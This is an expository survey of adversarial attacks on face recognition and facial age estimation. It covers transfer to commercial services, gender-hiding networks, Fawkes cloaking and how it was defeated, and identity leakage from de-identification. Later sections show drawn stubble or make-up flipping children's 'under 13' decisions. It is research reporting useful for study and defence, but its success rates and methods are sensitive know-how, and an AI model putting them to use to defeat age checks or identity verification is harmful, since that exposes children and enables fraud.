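### Transfer to unseen and commercial systems

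To measure transfer, Yang and colleagues computed adversarial images against each of their 15 models in turn, with a budget of 8 levels, and tested them on the other models. The images tended to fool models with a similar architecture or loss to the one they were computed against, and small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were easy to fool. Images computed against FaceNet, which has an unusual combination of architecture and loss, transferred worst.

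Adversarial images transfer less easily between face recognition models than between object classifiers. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because object classifiers tend to rely on similar parts of a picture, while the face recognition models they mapped relied on different parts. An image that attacks the eyes, for example, may fail against a model that relies more on the nose. The images transferred better when the researchers hid small squares around facial landmarks while computing the attack, so that it couldn't depend on one region.

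Adversarial images can also transfer more often in one direction than the other. Sharif and colleagues tested video frames that had dodged recognition by one network on a network of the other type. Between 44% and 52% of the frames that fooled a VGG network also fooled the matching OpenFace network, while 20% to 28% transferred from OpenFace to VGG. OpenFace's greater tendency to misidentify people in ordinary glasses may explain part of the difference. *Adversarial Image Translation* (2019), which allowed larger changes to the whole picture, found about 30% transfer in both directions between a VGG16 and a ResNet50 recognition model. When online workers compared 100 pairs of original and altered pictures, they judged that both showed the same person in 76.6% of their answers, so some of the alterations may have changed the apparent identity.

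An attacker who can submit many images doesn't need a substitute model, even if the system returns only "match" or "no match". Decision-based attacks start with a heavily altered image that already gets the answer the attacker wants, then query the system repeatedly to reduce the alteration while keeping that answer. *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (2021) reduced the number of queries required. Its attack succeeded against both a 50-layer ArcFace model and a more accurate 100-layer CurricularFace model, but needed larger perturbations against CurricularFace. The two models differ in more than depth, so this is only weak evidence that deeper networks are more robust.

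Several groups have tested commercial services:

- Yang and colleagues included services from Microsoft and Tencent and judged that neither showed acceptable robustness.
- *SemanticAdv* (2019), which edits facial attributes instead of adding noise, tested Face++ and AliYun. On Face++ it reached a success rate of 67.69% at a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.
- *Sibling-Attack* (2023) tested Face++ and Microsoft, using facial-attribute models to improve transfer.

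The Face++ figure depends heavily on its threshold, which has a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. That is a hundred times as high as the 1 in 100,000 that NIST uses to compare algorithms. The attackers also computed their images to pass a stricter threshold on their own model, with a false match rate below 1 in 10,000. This gave them a margin, since similarity usually drops when the images are used on a different model.

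These results show that keeping the weights secret did not protect commercial services between 2019 and 2023. They can't show how the same companies' current models would perform, because a company can replace the model behind a service at any time. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST's large-scale independent evaluations cover presentation attacks but don't explicitly address adversarial machine learning. The 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred to current commercial models, but these were general vision-language models rather than dedicated face recognition systems.

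In the 2025 challenge, Tremoço and colleagues used an ArcFace model as the substitute and excluded it from the evaluation. The private test contained 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks on good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications. Two of the four attack methods in the private test compute gradients. The other two lay a grid of black lines over the face or visibly corrupt the pixel values, so a system that fails against them tolerates damaged pictures poorly but may not be vulnerable to computed perturbations.

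The evidence for current models is uneven. ArcFace-type networks are still widely used in research, and there is no sign that newer training has removed their weakness to white-box attacks on image files. The exact budgets in *RobFR* apply only to the models it tested, none of which was a transformer. For worn attacks, the best recent evidence suggests that dodging works quite often against FaceNet but much less often against most newer networks. The high success rates for worn impersonation come from networks trained to recognize at most 143 people, and it is unsafe to assume they hold for a modern system that compares embeddings.

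### From gender classification to recognition

A perturbation that changes a model's answer about gender might also stop a recognition system from matching the person. Whether it does depends on how far the two models respond to the same pixel patterns. Suppose all pixel values have equally strong effects on a similarity score and the model is roughly linear. If a perturbation computed against a gender classifier happens to push a share q of the pixel values in the direction that lowers the similarity, its effect is

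(2q − 1) × the effect of a dodging attack with the same budget

A perturbation made to fool a gender classifier may push a share q of the pixels in the direction that harms face recognition, and the rest in the opposite direction. In this rough model, the pushes cancel at q = 50% and recognition is unaffected. In *RobFR*, a single gradient step of 1.97 levels was enough to break half of ArcFace's same-person matches. A gender perturbation of 8 levels would have the same effect if q were about 62%. A gender classifier and a face recognition model could therefore share only some of their features and still both fail on the same image.

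*Transferability Analysis of an Adversarial Attack on Gender Classification to Face Recognition* (2021) found that an attack on a VGG16-based gender classifier transferred to a separately trained face recognition model. The follow-up study, *Transferability analysis of adversarial attacks on gender classification to face recognition* (2022), added ResNet50 and a second attack, which uses a pixel-guided denoiser. It compared photographs with perturbations of equal size to those with perturbations of different sizes. The fast gradient sign method transferred to face recognition when the perturbations were of equal size. The denoiser attack did not transfer.

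Both attacks targeted the same gender classifiers, so the classifiers alone can't explain the different outcomes. A successful transfer suggests that gender and identity models respond to some of the same patterns. Those patterns may have nothing to do with gender, though, because the models also shared an architecture and may have had the same general weaknesses. A failed transfer, in which a perturbation changes the predicted gender but not the face match, means that the gender classifier uses some patterns that recognition hardly depends on.

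Other experiments also suggest that face recognition and gender classification use partly overlapping features. Rezgui (2024), in *Enhancing Soft Biometric Face Template Privacy With Mutual Information Based Image*, notes that the embeddings of recognition networks contain features from which a gender classifier can learn. A match may not depend on this gender information, however. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) tested this by generating new versions of CelebA faces with a different apparent gender that FaceNet would still accept as the same person. The average success rate was 69.8%, with thirty annotators judging some of the criteria. The result shows that FaceNet can match two faces that most people would assign to different people. It doesn't mean that FaceNet often confuses men with women in ordinary photographs, because the attack searched for such images deliberately.

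*Sibling-Attack* computed each adversarial image against a face recognition model and a facial-attribute model together. These images transferred better to unseen recognition models than images computed against recognition models alone. Attributes of the mouth region helped less than attributes of other regions. The attribute model probably makes the attack rely less on patterns specific to one recognition network and more on patterns that many face models share. The perturbations fit this explanation because they showed the outline of a face and some of its parts, while perturbations computed against recognition models alone did not.

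## Can perturbations protect people's privacy?

Perturbations can hide a face from some existing models, but they offer much weaker protection against models trained later. People use them for two purposes. An organisation that stores photographs for recognition may want to stop anyone from extracting other information, such as gender, while still being able to match the faces. Someone who posts pictures online may want to stop recognition systems from matching the faces in them.

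### Hiding gender while keeping the match

*Semi-Adversarial Networks* (Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues, 2017) presents a network that alters a photograph so that gender classifiers get the person's gender wrong but face matchers still match the photograph to the right person. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, makes the changes. It receives a face together with the average face of the person's own gender, computed from tens of thousands of CelebA photographs. Just before producing the final picture, it mixes in an average face again. The output is called x_s if this average face is of the person's own gender, and x_o, the version meant to hide gender, if it is of the opposite gender.

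Mirjalili and colleagues began by training the autoencoder simply to reproduce its input. They then attached a gender classifier, which was right for 96% of CelebA test faces, and a recognition network, VGG-Face. The weights of both stayed fixed while training adjusted the autoencoder to lower

loss = S(y, g(x_s)) + S(1 − y, g(x_o)) + ‖f(x_s) − f(x)‖²

Here y is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, g is the classifier's probability of "male", f is the embedding, and S is −ln of the probability that the classifier gives to the stated label. For Anna's photograph, the middle term is small if the classifier classifies x_o as male. The last term keeps the embedding close to that of the original photograph. Without the term containing x_s and the true label, the autoencoder fitted its changes too closely to the one classifier used in training.

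Once trained, the autoencoder can process a new photograph without the attached networks and without computing gradients. It still needs the person's gender label, which determines the average face to mix in.

Mirjalili and colleagues tested with software not used in training: IntraFace, a research program, and two commercial products, a gender classifier they call G-COTS and a face matcher. The table shows results before and after the change, using x_o. The last column is the share of same-person pairs that the matcher accepted at a false match rate of 1%.

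| Test photographs | IntraFace gender error | G-COTS gender error | Same-person pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 19.7% to 39.3% | 2.2% to 13.6% | not reported |
| MUCT | 8.0% to 39.2% | 5.1% to 25.4% | 99.88% to 98.44% |
| LFW | 33.4% to 72.5% | 2.8% to 18.8% | 90.29% to 83.45% |
| AR-face | 16.9% to 53.8% | 9.3% to 26.9% | 94.97% to 90.81% |

G-COTS made several times as many errors on the altered faces as on the originals, but it still classified 73% to 86% of them correctly. An older method that blends two faces raised G-COTS's error rate to between 41% and 54%, but it made matching so inaccurate that the pictures were no longer useful for recognition.

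A higher error rate doesn't always mean more privacy. On LFW, someone who knew that every picture had gone through the autoencoder could reverse IntraFace's answers and be right 72.5% of the time, more often than IntraFace was on the original photographs (66.6%). An error rate near 50% is ideal for privacy because the answers then carry no information.

The perturbations also reduce matching accuracy more than they appear to. On LFW, the matcher missed 16.6% of same-person pairs, up from 9.7%. A likely reason is that the loss function's matching term applies to x_s and not to x_o. These results use a lenient false match rate of 1%, and the effect at a stricter threshold is unknown.

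### Five networks instead of one

A single autoencoder did not reliably fool classifiers it was not trained against. Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2018), in *Gender Privacy*, therefore trained five autoencoders, each against its own gender classifier. The classifiers had different random starting weights and training data. For each classifier, the researchers took a random tenth of the photographs of Black people in CelebA and duplicated them 40 times. The duplication lowered the classifiers' average error from 6.3% to 5.6% on MORPH, where 77% of the photographs show Black people.

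The new version also changed less of the face. The original average faces ignored age and race, so mixing one into a photograph could change how old the person looked or what race they appeared to be. The new version uses eight average faces, one for each combination of gender, two age groups and two races. For example, it mixes a young white woman's photograph with the average face of young white men.

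Mirjalili and colleagues tested the ensemble on nine gender classifiers and four face matchers that they had not used in training. For every classifier, at least one of the five outputs made its predictions worse, though some outputs made them better. Picking the best output for each photograph requires the classifier's scores, which a database operator normally wouldn't have. The practical option is to pick one at random, which in most cases hid gender better than the original network did. Random selection also prevents an observer from reversing the classifier's answers to recover the gender. Face matching stayed close to its original level, with small losses for FaceNet and OpenFace. The researchers left open how well the pictures hide gender from people.

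### Cloaking photographs before someone collects them

Someone who wants to avoid being recognized by a street camera could wear something that disrupts recognition, such as face paint in a computed pattern, or alter the photographs that the system uses to learn their face. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) takes the second approach. It is meant to counter companies like Clearview AI, which had collected more than 3 billion online photographs without consent.

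Suppose Anna wants to post a photograph x. Fawkes picks a person whose face is very different from hers, takes a photograph t of that person, and searches for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖f(t) − f(x + δ)‖

while keeping a measure of visible difference below a limit, typically 0.007. Shan and colleagues call the perturbation a cloak. To a friend, the picture still shows Anna, but its embedding lies near the stranger's. If a company collects Anna's cloaked pictures and trains a model on them, the model attaches her name to the wrong region of the embedding space. When a camera later photographs her real face, the embedding falls where it always did, and the model gives it the name of whoever is now nearest. Changing training data to cause later errors is called data poisoning.

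In 2020 Shan and colleagues claimed at least 95% protection however the company trained its model. They measured protection as the share of new, unaltered photographs that the model fails to identify correctly. To make cloaks transfer, they computed them on models trained to resist adversarial images. They also tested three commercial services with 82 photographs of one of the researchers, 50 for enrolment and 32 for testing. Ordinary cloaks gave 100% protection on Microsoft Azure, 34% on Amazon Rekognition and none on Face++. The stronger cloaks gave 100% on all three. This test covered only one person, so it gives little evidence of how protection varies between faces.

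Shan and colleagues also reported weaknesses. Protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's photographs in the training data were uncloaked. Protection was 64% against a model trained very heavily to resist perturbations, and a more visible cloak restored it to 100%.

### A published photograph can't be updated

The protection soon weakened. In early 2021 the Fawkes team reported evidence that Azure had trained against their cloaks, and they patched the tool, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026). In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) then tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities, 20 of whom took turns as the person seeking protection. The table shows which tools still worked.

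| Recognition model | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | yes | yes | yes |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | no | yes | yes |
| MagFace (March 2021) | no | no | yes |
| CLIP, adapted to faces (January 2021) | no | no | no |

The original Fawkes worked only against WebFace, the model it used to compute its cloaks. This is far worse than Shan and colleagues claimed in 2020, and the way each study identified faces may explain part of the gap. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used similarity matching, assigning each new photograph to the person with the nearest stored embedding. Shan and colleagues mostly trained a classifier and said they had not designed cloaks for similarity matching.

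A company can also defeat a cloak without waiting for a better model. Because the tools are public, it can run its own photographs through them and train on both versions. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with pictures of half of the celebrities. The ordinary WebFace model had misidentified people who used the tools 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. After the extra training, the model's error rate was no higher for people who used the tools than for anyone else. A separate detector identified altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall.

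These results support the more general objection that Anna can't change a photograph's cloak once a company has copied the photograph, while the company can choose a new model years later. Pictures of her at 20 can still identify her at 30, because her face changes slowly. The cloak must therefore work against every model that anyone applies to the picture over that period. If a cloak had an independent 80% chance of working against each new generation of models, its chance of working against all of the next five would be about 33%.

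Better cloaks on new photographs don't solve this, because the company can use the old ones instead. When half of a person's pictures carried the original Fawkes cloak and half the improved one, a model had an error rate of only 6%, although the improved cloak alone had always fooled it. Adding a single unaltered picture to an otherwise protected set also greatly reduced the protection. Most people already have unaltered pictures online, so even a perfect cloak would come too late to protect them.

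The table is only partial evidence about how well cloaks will work against future models. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so the cloaks' failures against them show that cloaks don't transfer to every existing model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly, using ImageNet pictures. They computed adversarial images against four networks available in 2015. The images fooled other networks from that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

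### Replies to the objection

Shan and colleagues, who developed Fawkes, called their system a first step and wrote that a later workaround could expose previously protected pictures. In a news item from the University of Chicago's computer science department, team member Ben Zhao predicted short-term countermeasures but a lasting role for such tools. Another University of Chicago item describes the contest with Azure as a "cat-and-mouse arms race". That description fits photographs that people have not yet posted. Once a company holds a photograph, it can keep improving its recognition methods, but people can no longer change the cloak on that copy.

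Shan and colleagues also noted that making a model resistant to perturbations usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures, which might deter a company from doing it for the sake of a few users. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found a way to avoid this loss with little extra computation. Their system ran an accurate model first and used a resistant one only when the accurate model had low confidence. Fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures needed both models, and overall accuracy was at least as high as with the accurate model alone.

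People could also cooperate. Shan and colleagues proposed a second online account with pictures perturbed to lie close to the user's real embedding, so that a model learns someone else's name for that region of the embedding space. With this account, protection stayed above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's own pictures were uncloaked. *FoggySight* (2020) also uses collaborative poisoning. A company can get around both methods by using only photographs from before such tools existed.

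Secret randomness might help against companies that train on the public tools. If each user's cloak depended on a private random choice, a model that resists one person's cloak might not resist another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe designing such a cloak as an open problem. The cloak would still be vulnerable to a company that waited for better models.

The most persuasive reply is that imperfect protection can still be worth having, as the Chicago laboratory argued about Glaze, its tool for protecting artists' work. This is a good argument for people who would post their photographs anyway, since a cloak makes a search harder for a while. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry about people who would otherwise have kept their photographs offline. If these people post because they trust the cloak, they end up with less privacy than before.

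Fawkes had been downloaded more than 840,000 times by May 2022. BGR found it still available in early 2026 but considered its effect on newer systems unclear. Papers on later methods have reported strong results, such as the 8% recognition rate for protected people in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021). The effect of these methods on newer systems is also uncertain, because a protected photograph stays the same when recognition models change.

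### Where de-identified faces still leak identity

De-identification usually changes an image much more than an adversarial perturbation does. It aims to prevent both software and people from recognising the person, while keeping details such as pose and expression usable. This suits organisations that want to analyse video of people without knowing who they are, but it is less useful for a profile picture that friends should recognise.

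Blurring is the most familiar method, but according to *Face De-Identification*, a blur weak enough to keep useful details often leaves the person recognisable. A more formal method, k-Same, replaces each face with the average of k similar faces. If k is 10, a recogniser can be right at most 10% of the time. But this guarantee covers only a closed set of people and fails if the attacker has other information about them.

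Newer systems generate a replacement face. FIVA, for example, uses ArcFace to extract the person's identity, chooses a sufficiently different fake identity, and generates a new face to match it. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the input is an adversarial image. If the perturbation makes ArcFace misidentify the person, FIVA chooses a fake identity that differs from the wrong one, and the new face may still reveal who the person is.

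The table shows how often FIVA's output still matched the original person, averaged over six recognition models and ten kinds of alteration, from faint noise to artificial snow and fog.

| Model used to compute the attack | False match rate 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| FaceNet | 1.74% | 0.69% | 0.19% |
| CosFace | 8.49% | 4.90% | 1.44% |
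| ElasticFace | 8.92% | 5.41% | 1.62% |
| ArcFace, as used by FIVA | 20.09% | 14.71% | 7.26% |

FIVA hid identity almost completely on ordinary photographs. Attackers could still make it leak identity without access to its weights, although they did better with a model whose embeddings work like ArcFace's.

Rosberg and colleagues reduced the leakage by training ArcFace further on adversarial images. Training on one kind of learned perturbation cut the rate from the table's 14.71% to 7.53%. But on unattacked photographs, the average match rate at the 1-in-1,000 threshold rose from 0.17% to 0.98%, entirely because of MagFace, one of the six recognition models. The researchers then blurred the copy of the picture that goes to ArcFace, while the part of FIVA that draws the new face still received the sharp original. This cut leakage almost to zero at the strictest threshold. They haven't tested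 perturbations designed to survive the blur.

The practical danger depends on who could carry out such an attack. Anyone who can edit the file before FIVA processes it usually already has the identifiable picture. A pattern placed in front of the camera would be more worrying because it could expose people in footage the attacker sees only after de-identification. Rosberg and colleagues leave such physical attacks to future work.

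### Should researchers publish these tools?

The case for publication is that people have few other defences against searches they never agreed to. Shan and colleagues describe stalkers who can find a stranger's name and social media profiles from one snapshot. A free tool gives people some control over their pictures, and publishing the research lets others find the tool's faults, as happened with Fawkes.

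The same methods can also help people evade legitimate checks. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could use Fawkes to hide from agencies that rely on services like Clearview AI, though they expect less effect on agencies with lawful access to their own photographs. Other methods are closer to fraud, such as AT3D, a 3D-printed attack that *Face De-Identification* includes among its privacy techniques. AT3D got past four commercial anti-spoofing services and two access control systems. Mirjalili and colleagues say that their network would adapt easily to age. Hiding age could protect people from profiling based on stored photographs, but it would also defeat age checks.

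Cloaking can also harm bystanders. When Fawkes works as intended, the model may label Anna's face with another person's name, and a police search could then lead to that person. A strict match threshold would reduce this risk because the system could return no match instead of the wrong name.

Timing puts people who cloak their photographs at a disadvantage, because they have to alter the pictures before the company chooses its model. Someone who alters a face or an image during a check can study the existing system and adapt to it, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say favours the attacker. This research may therefore help fraudsters more than people trying to protect old photographs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legal limits on face recognition to protect them from searches they haven't consented to, because a law can restrict the use of photographs that companies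 have already collected.

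## Can make-up or a drawn beard defeat an age check?

A drawn beard can defeat some models that estimate age from a face. In a study from July 2026, digitally drawn stubble turned 20.8% of correct "under 13" decisions into wrong ones on average, and up to 61.4% for one model. There is much less evidence about the checks that websites run. Parents and children have described drawn facial hair getting past them, but these accounts don't show how often it works.

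### From an estimated age to a pass or fail

The simplest age check compares a model's estimate f(x) with a threshold τ:

pass if f(x) ≥ τ, fail if f(x) < τ

Some models return an age in years. Others return probabilities for age groups, and a common way to get a single number is to average the groups' ages, weighted by probability. Suppose a model gives a nine-year-old's photograph a 60% probability of belonging to the 3–9 group, 30% for 10–19 and 10% for 20–29 (the numbers are invented). With group midpoints of 6, 14.5 and 24.5, the estimate is

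0.60 × 6 + 0.30 × 14.5 + 0.10 × 24.5 = 10.4 years

If lipstick changes the probabilities to 45%, 30% and 25%, the estimate rises to 13.2. This small increase in the probability of the adult groups is enough for the child to pass a threshold of 13, although 3–9 is still the most probable group.

Because age estimates are inexact, a service for over-18s only commonly requires an estimated age of at least 25, known as the challenge age, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. Raising the threshold from 18 to 25 lets fewer 17-year-olds through but forces more 20-year-olds to prove their age another way. NIST describes this trade-off with two error rates: FPR(x, y), the share of x-year-olds whose estimated age is y or higher, and FNR(x, y), the share whose estimated age is below y.

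### Why websites now estimate ages

In the UK, the main reason for age checks is the Online Safety Act. Since July 2025, services that don't prohibit pornography or content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders have had to use "highly effective age assurance" to keep it from under-18s. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator.

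Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) covers 32 services. They completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Facial age estimation was the method they offered most often. Some had left out a challenge age or liveness detection, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera.

Platforms such as Instagram and Facebook set their own minimum age of 13, which the Act doesn't require. In June 2026, the UK government announced a ban on under-16s using certain social media services. It expects the ban to take effect in spring 2027. To inform the debate, the regulator Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods* lists the four methods Ofcom judged effective at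 this age: matching a face to photo ID, digital ID services, banking-based checks and facial age estimation. Ofcom also accepted that children can get around any method to some extent, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom To Issue Guidance On How Age Checks At 16 Can Support* (2026) notes.

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, also looks for underage users among existing accounts. In May 2026 it announced that its software would scan photos and videos for clues to age such as "height or bone structure", according to a statement quoted by 9to5Mac. A few days earlier, the European Commission had issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to keep under-13s off its platforms, DW reports. In September, Fortune (2026) described a settlement in which Meta agreed to strengthen its age checks and submit them to regular outside audits.

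A system that estimates age from posts and activity can't block a child at sign-up, because it has nothing to analyse yet. It also uses photos that people took for other reasons, so lipstick in a party photo might raise an age estimate even if nobody meant to deceive the software.

### A moustache drawn with an eyebrow pencil

The best-known case comes from *The Online Safety Act* (Internet Matters, 2026). Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, held focus groups with 23 children and 21 parents in February 2026. The mother of a 12-year-old boy said she had caught him drawing a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and that the check "verified him as 15 years old". Participants reported several other instances in which drawn facial hair had worked. WIRED's 2026 article *A Kid With a Fake Mustache Tricked an Online Age-Verification Tool* may concern the same boy.

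It is unclear whether the moustache made the difference, because the mother's published comment doesn't name the platform or give the boy's estimated age without it. Another 12-year-old in the focus groups said that Roblox, a gaming platform, had also estimated his age as 15, and Internet Matters uses his story as an example of software misjudging children who were honest. A child estimated to be 15 would pass a threshold of 13 but fail one of 16 or 18.

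Drawn facial hair is probably a minor way of getting past age checks. Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 in autumn 2025, and 32% said they had bypassed an age check in the previous two months. The most common methods were entering a false birthdate (13%) and using someone else's login (9%). Only 3% had used a random photo to pass facial age estimation. The survey has no separate figure for drawn facial hair.

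In its *Response to Internet Matters report*, the Age Verification Providers Association, the industry's trade body, dismissed the focus-group stories as anecdotes. It said that credible liveness detection should not accept a cartoon character or a drawn moustache, and blamed substandard implementations where it does. This is convincing for the cartoon character, but a boy with a drawn moustache is a live person, so the software would have to recognise the drawing or estimate his age correctly in spite of it.

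### Four alterations and seven models

In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos measured how such alterations affect age estimates from photographs of children. Their program located landmarks on each face and drew stubble, a moustache, eye make-up or lipstick. They kept the drawings crude to approximate what a child could do with a marker or ordinary cosmetics. Each altered picture was otherwise identical to the original, so any change in the estimate came from the drawing.

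The photographs came from three collections: UTKFace (ages 6–12), Adience (the 4–6 and 8–13 groups) and FairFace (ages 3–9). The age threshold was 13 throughout. The main measure was the flip rate, the share of children whom a model correctly placed under 13 before the alteration but wrongly placed at 13 or over afterwards.

Three of the seven models, FairFace, MiVOLO and ViT-Age, are vision models trained to estimate age. (The FairFace model shares its name with the collection.) SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2 were trained on images and text, then adapted to predict age groups. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6 are general multimodal language models, which the researchers asked to give an age as a whole number. The table gives the flip rates on Adience, with the average over all models and collections in the last row.

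| Model | Stubble | Lipstick | Eye make-up | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 30.3% | 4.7% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| MiVOLO | 42.5% | 7.5% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| ViT-Age | 10.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 16.2% | 17.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 14.4% | 9.7% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.4% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Average, three collections | 20.8% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

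MiVOLO did worst with stubble, which raised its estimates on Adience by an average of 6.8 years. On the other two collections, its flip rate was about 61%. MiVOLO normally uses the body as well as the face, but these collections contain only face crops, so the full model might do better. Excluding MiVOLO lowers the average flip rate for stubble from 20.8% to 15.1%.

SigLIP2 was more sensitive to lipstick, which flipped 39.5% of its correct decisions on UTKFace. A child who knew nothing about the model could try several alterations, and at least as many children would pass this way as with the most effective of them alone.

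LLaVA-1.6 was the most resistant model in every test, and its accuracy alone doesn't explain why. Its average error on unaltered faces was 3.2 years, close to ViT-Age's 3.3, yet on UTKFace stubble flipped 7.3% of its correct decisions and 37.3% of ViT-Age's. A model can also get a low flip rate by underestimating ages, because the altered photographs show only children. If it answered "8" for every face, its flip rate would be zero. LLaVA-1.6 isn't doing that, because its errors were small on a separate set that included older people. But Sarridis and colleagues don't report how many people aged 13 or over each model would turn away.

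The drawn moustache, the disguise in the news stories, had almost no overall effect. The models correctly classified 87.9% of the children both with and without it, because it turned about as many passes into fails as fails into passes. It raised MiVOLO's accuracy on UTKFace from 80.4% to 86.7%.

When the researchers made the alterations more realistic by adding them with Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, the average flip rate rose from 2.5% to 15.7% for moustaches and from 20.8% to 36.3% for beards. For lipstick it fell slightly, from 9.9% to 8.8%. However, a child can't draw a photorealistic beard with a pencil, and an image generator may change more of the face than intended. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, generated face paint fooled recognition networks far more often than real paint did.

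Adience's 8–13 group includes 13-year-olds, who should pass the check, but the study counts them as underage. If ages are evenly spread within the group, about one child in six is 13. Their estimates are also likely to be close to the threshold, which makes the decisions easy to flip. This can't explain the main result, because stubble flipped more of the correct decisions on the two datasets without this problem. The average was 17.3% on Adience, 18.5% on FairFace, where every child was under 10, and 26.5% on UTKFace, where the labels give exact ages.

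### Learned shortcuts and computed perturbations

A likely reason for these errors is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that predicts the right answer in its training photographs and is easier to learn than the intended concept. In CelebA, for example, blond hair is strongly correlated with being a woman, so a gender classifier can learn to use hair colour. Facial hair is slightly different because it really is related to age, so relying on it works well for ordinary photographs but fails when a child fakes it.

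The results don't fully prove this explanation. If the models had simply learned that facial hair means adulthood, the drawn moustache should have worked too. The moustache may not have looked real enough, which would fit the stronger effect of the photorealistic version. Stubble also covers more of the face, and some models may have reacted to darker skin texture around the jaw rather than to a beard. Drawing the same number of dark marks on the forehead would help distinguish these possibilities.

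A gradient attack needs the target model's weights, a substitute model or many queries, while a child drawing stubble needs only a guess about what the model has learned. The same guess can work on several models because they learned from similar photographs. Drawn stubble is also easier to see. A perturbation budget of 4/256 was enough to ruin the accuracy of Liao's age classifiers on Adience, but it is too small to produce visible stubble.

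Drawn beards and tiny pixel changes both exploit what Ilyas and colleagues call useful but non-robust features, which help to predict the right answer until someone alters the picture. The presence of a beard may be a robust feature if an attacker can only make tiny pixel changes, but not if the attacker can draw a beard with an eyebrow pencil. A model that resists one kind of alteration may therefore still be vulnerable to the other.

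### Results by race and gender

Sarridis and colleagues also broke down the flip rates for the FairFace collection, averaged over the seven models.

| Group | Stubble | Lipstick | Eye make-up | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 17.7% | 10.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Black | 23.7% | 11.4% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| East Asian | 13.9% | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.2% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
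| Indian | 24.0% | 10.1% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| Latino | 17.9% | 9.2% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| Male | 17.9% | 7.8% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Female | 19.2% | 10.2% | 4.8% | 2.0% |

Stubble flipped the decisions for Indian and Black children about 1.7 times as often as for East Asian children. The researchers conclude that every alteration affects girls more than boys, but the gap for moustaches is only 0.1 percentage points, and the breakdown has no margins of error. Eye make-up shows a more substantial gap, flipping the decisions for girls twice as often as for boys.

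These differences could arise even if stubble raised the models' age estimates equally for all faces. If a model already overestimates the ages of children in one group, their estimates start closer to 13, and a smaller increase puts them over the threshold.

### Teaching a model to ignore the drawing

The researchers then tried to repair the models by training a small classifier on each network's internal features to separate underage faces from older ones, leaving the network itself unchanged. They trained it on FairFace photographs plus a few altered pictures of children, equal to 1%, 5% or 10% of the number of underage photographs. They measured worst-group accuracy, the share of children still correctly classified under the alteration that caused the most errors.

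When 1% of the training pictures were altered, ordinary training on MiVOLO's features gave a worst-group accuracy of 59.2%. A method called BPA raised this to 93.0% and cut the flip rate for stubble from 34.3% to 3.7%. Both classifiers were trained on the altered pictures, so these gains came from BPA. It groups training faces with similar features into clusters and reweights the clusters so that unusual cases, such as children with beards, have more influence. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy rose to 81.4% when 10% of the pictures were altered.

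The repair shows that MiVOLO's features contain enough information to distinguish most of the children in these altered images from older people. But only children had drawings on their faces in the training data, so the classifier may have learned that a drawn overlay means "underage". This shortcut would improve the test results, because the test used the same kind of overlay and included no older people whom the classifier might wrongly refuse. A fairer test would use real make-up on both children and adults.

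### How far this applies to real checks

Whether an alteration gets someone past an age check depends on how far their estimated age is below the threshold. Stubble raised estimates by an average of 2.9 years, more than enough to raise an estimate from 12 to 13. In Biometric Update's *Ofcom identifies 4 age assurance methods as highly-effective for 16 year-olds*, Julie Dawson of the age-check company Yoti suggests a threshold of 17 or 17.5 for a check at 16. A 15-year-old whose age is estimated accurately would have to look 2 to 2.5 years older to pass. For a check at 18 with a challenge age of 25, a 17-year-old would have to look 8 years older. If stubble has a similar effect on teenagers, which the study didn't test, checks at 13 and 16 are much more vulnerable to it than the check at 18.

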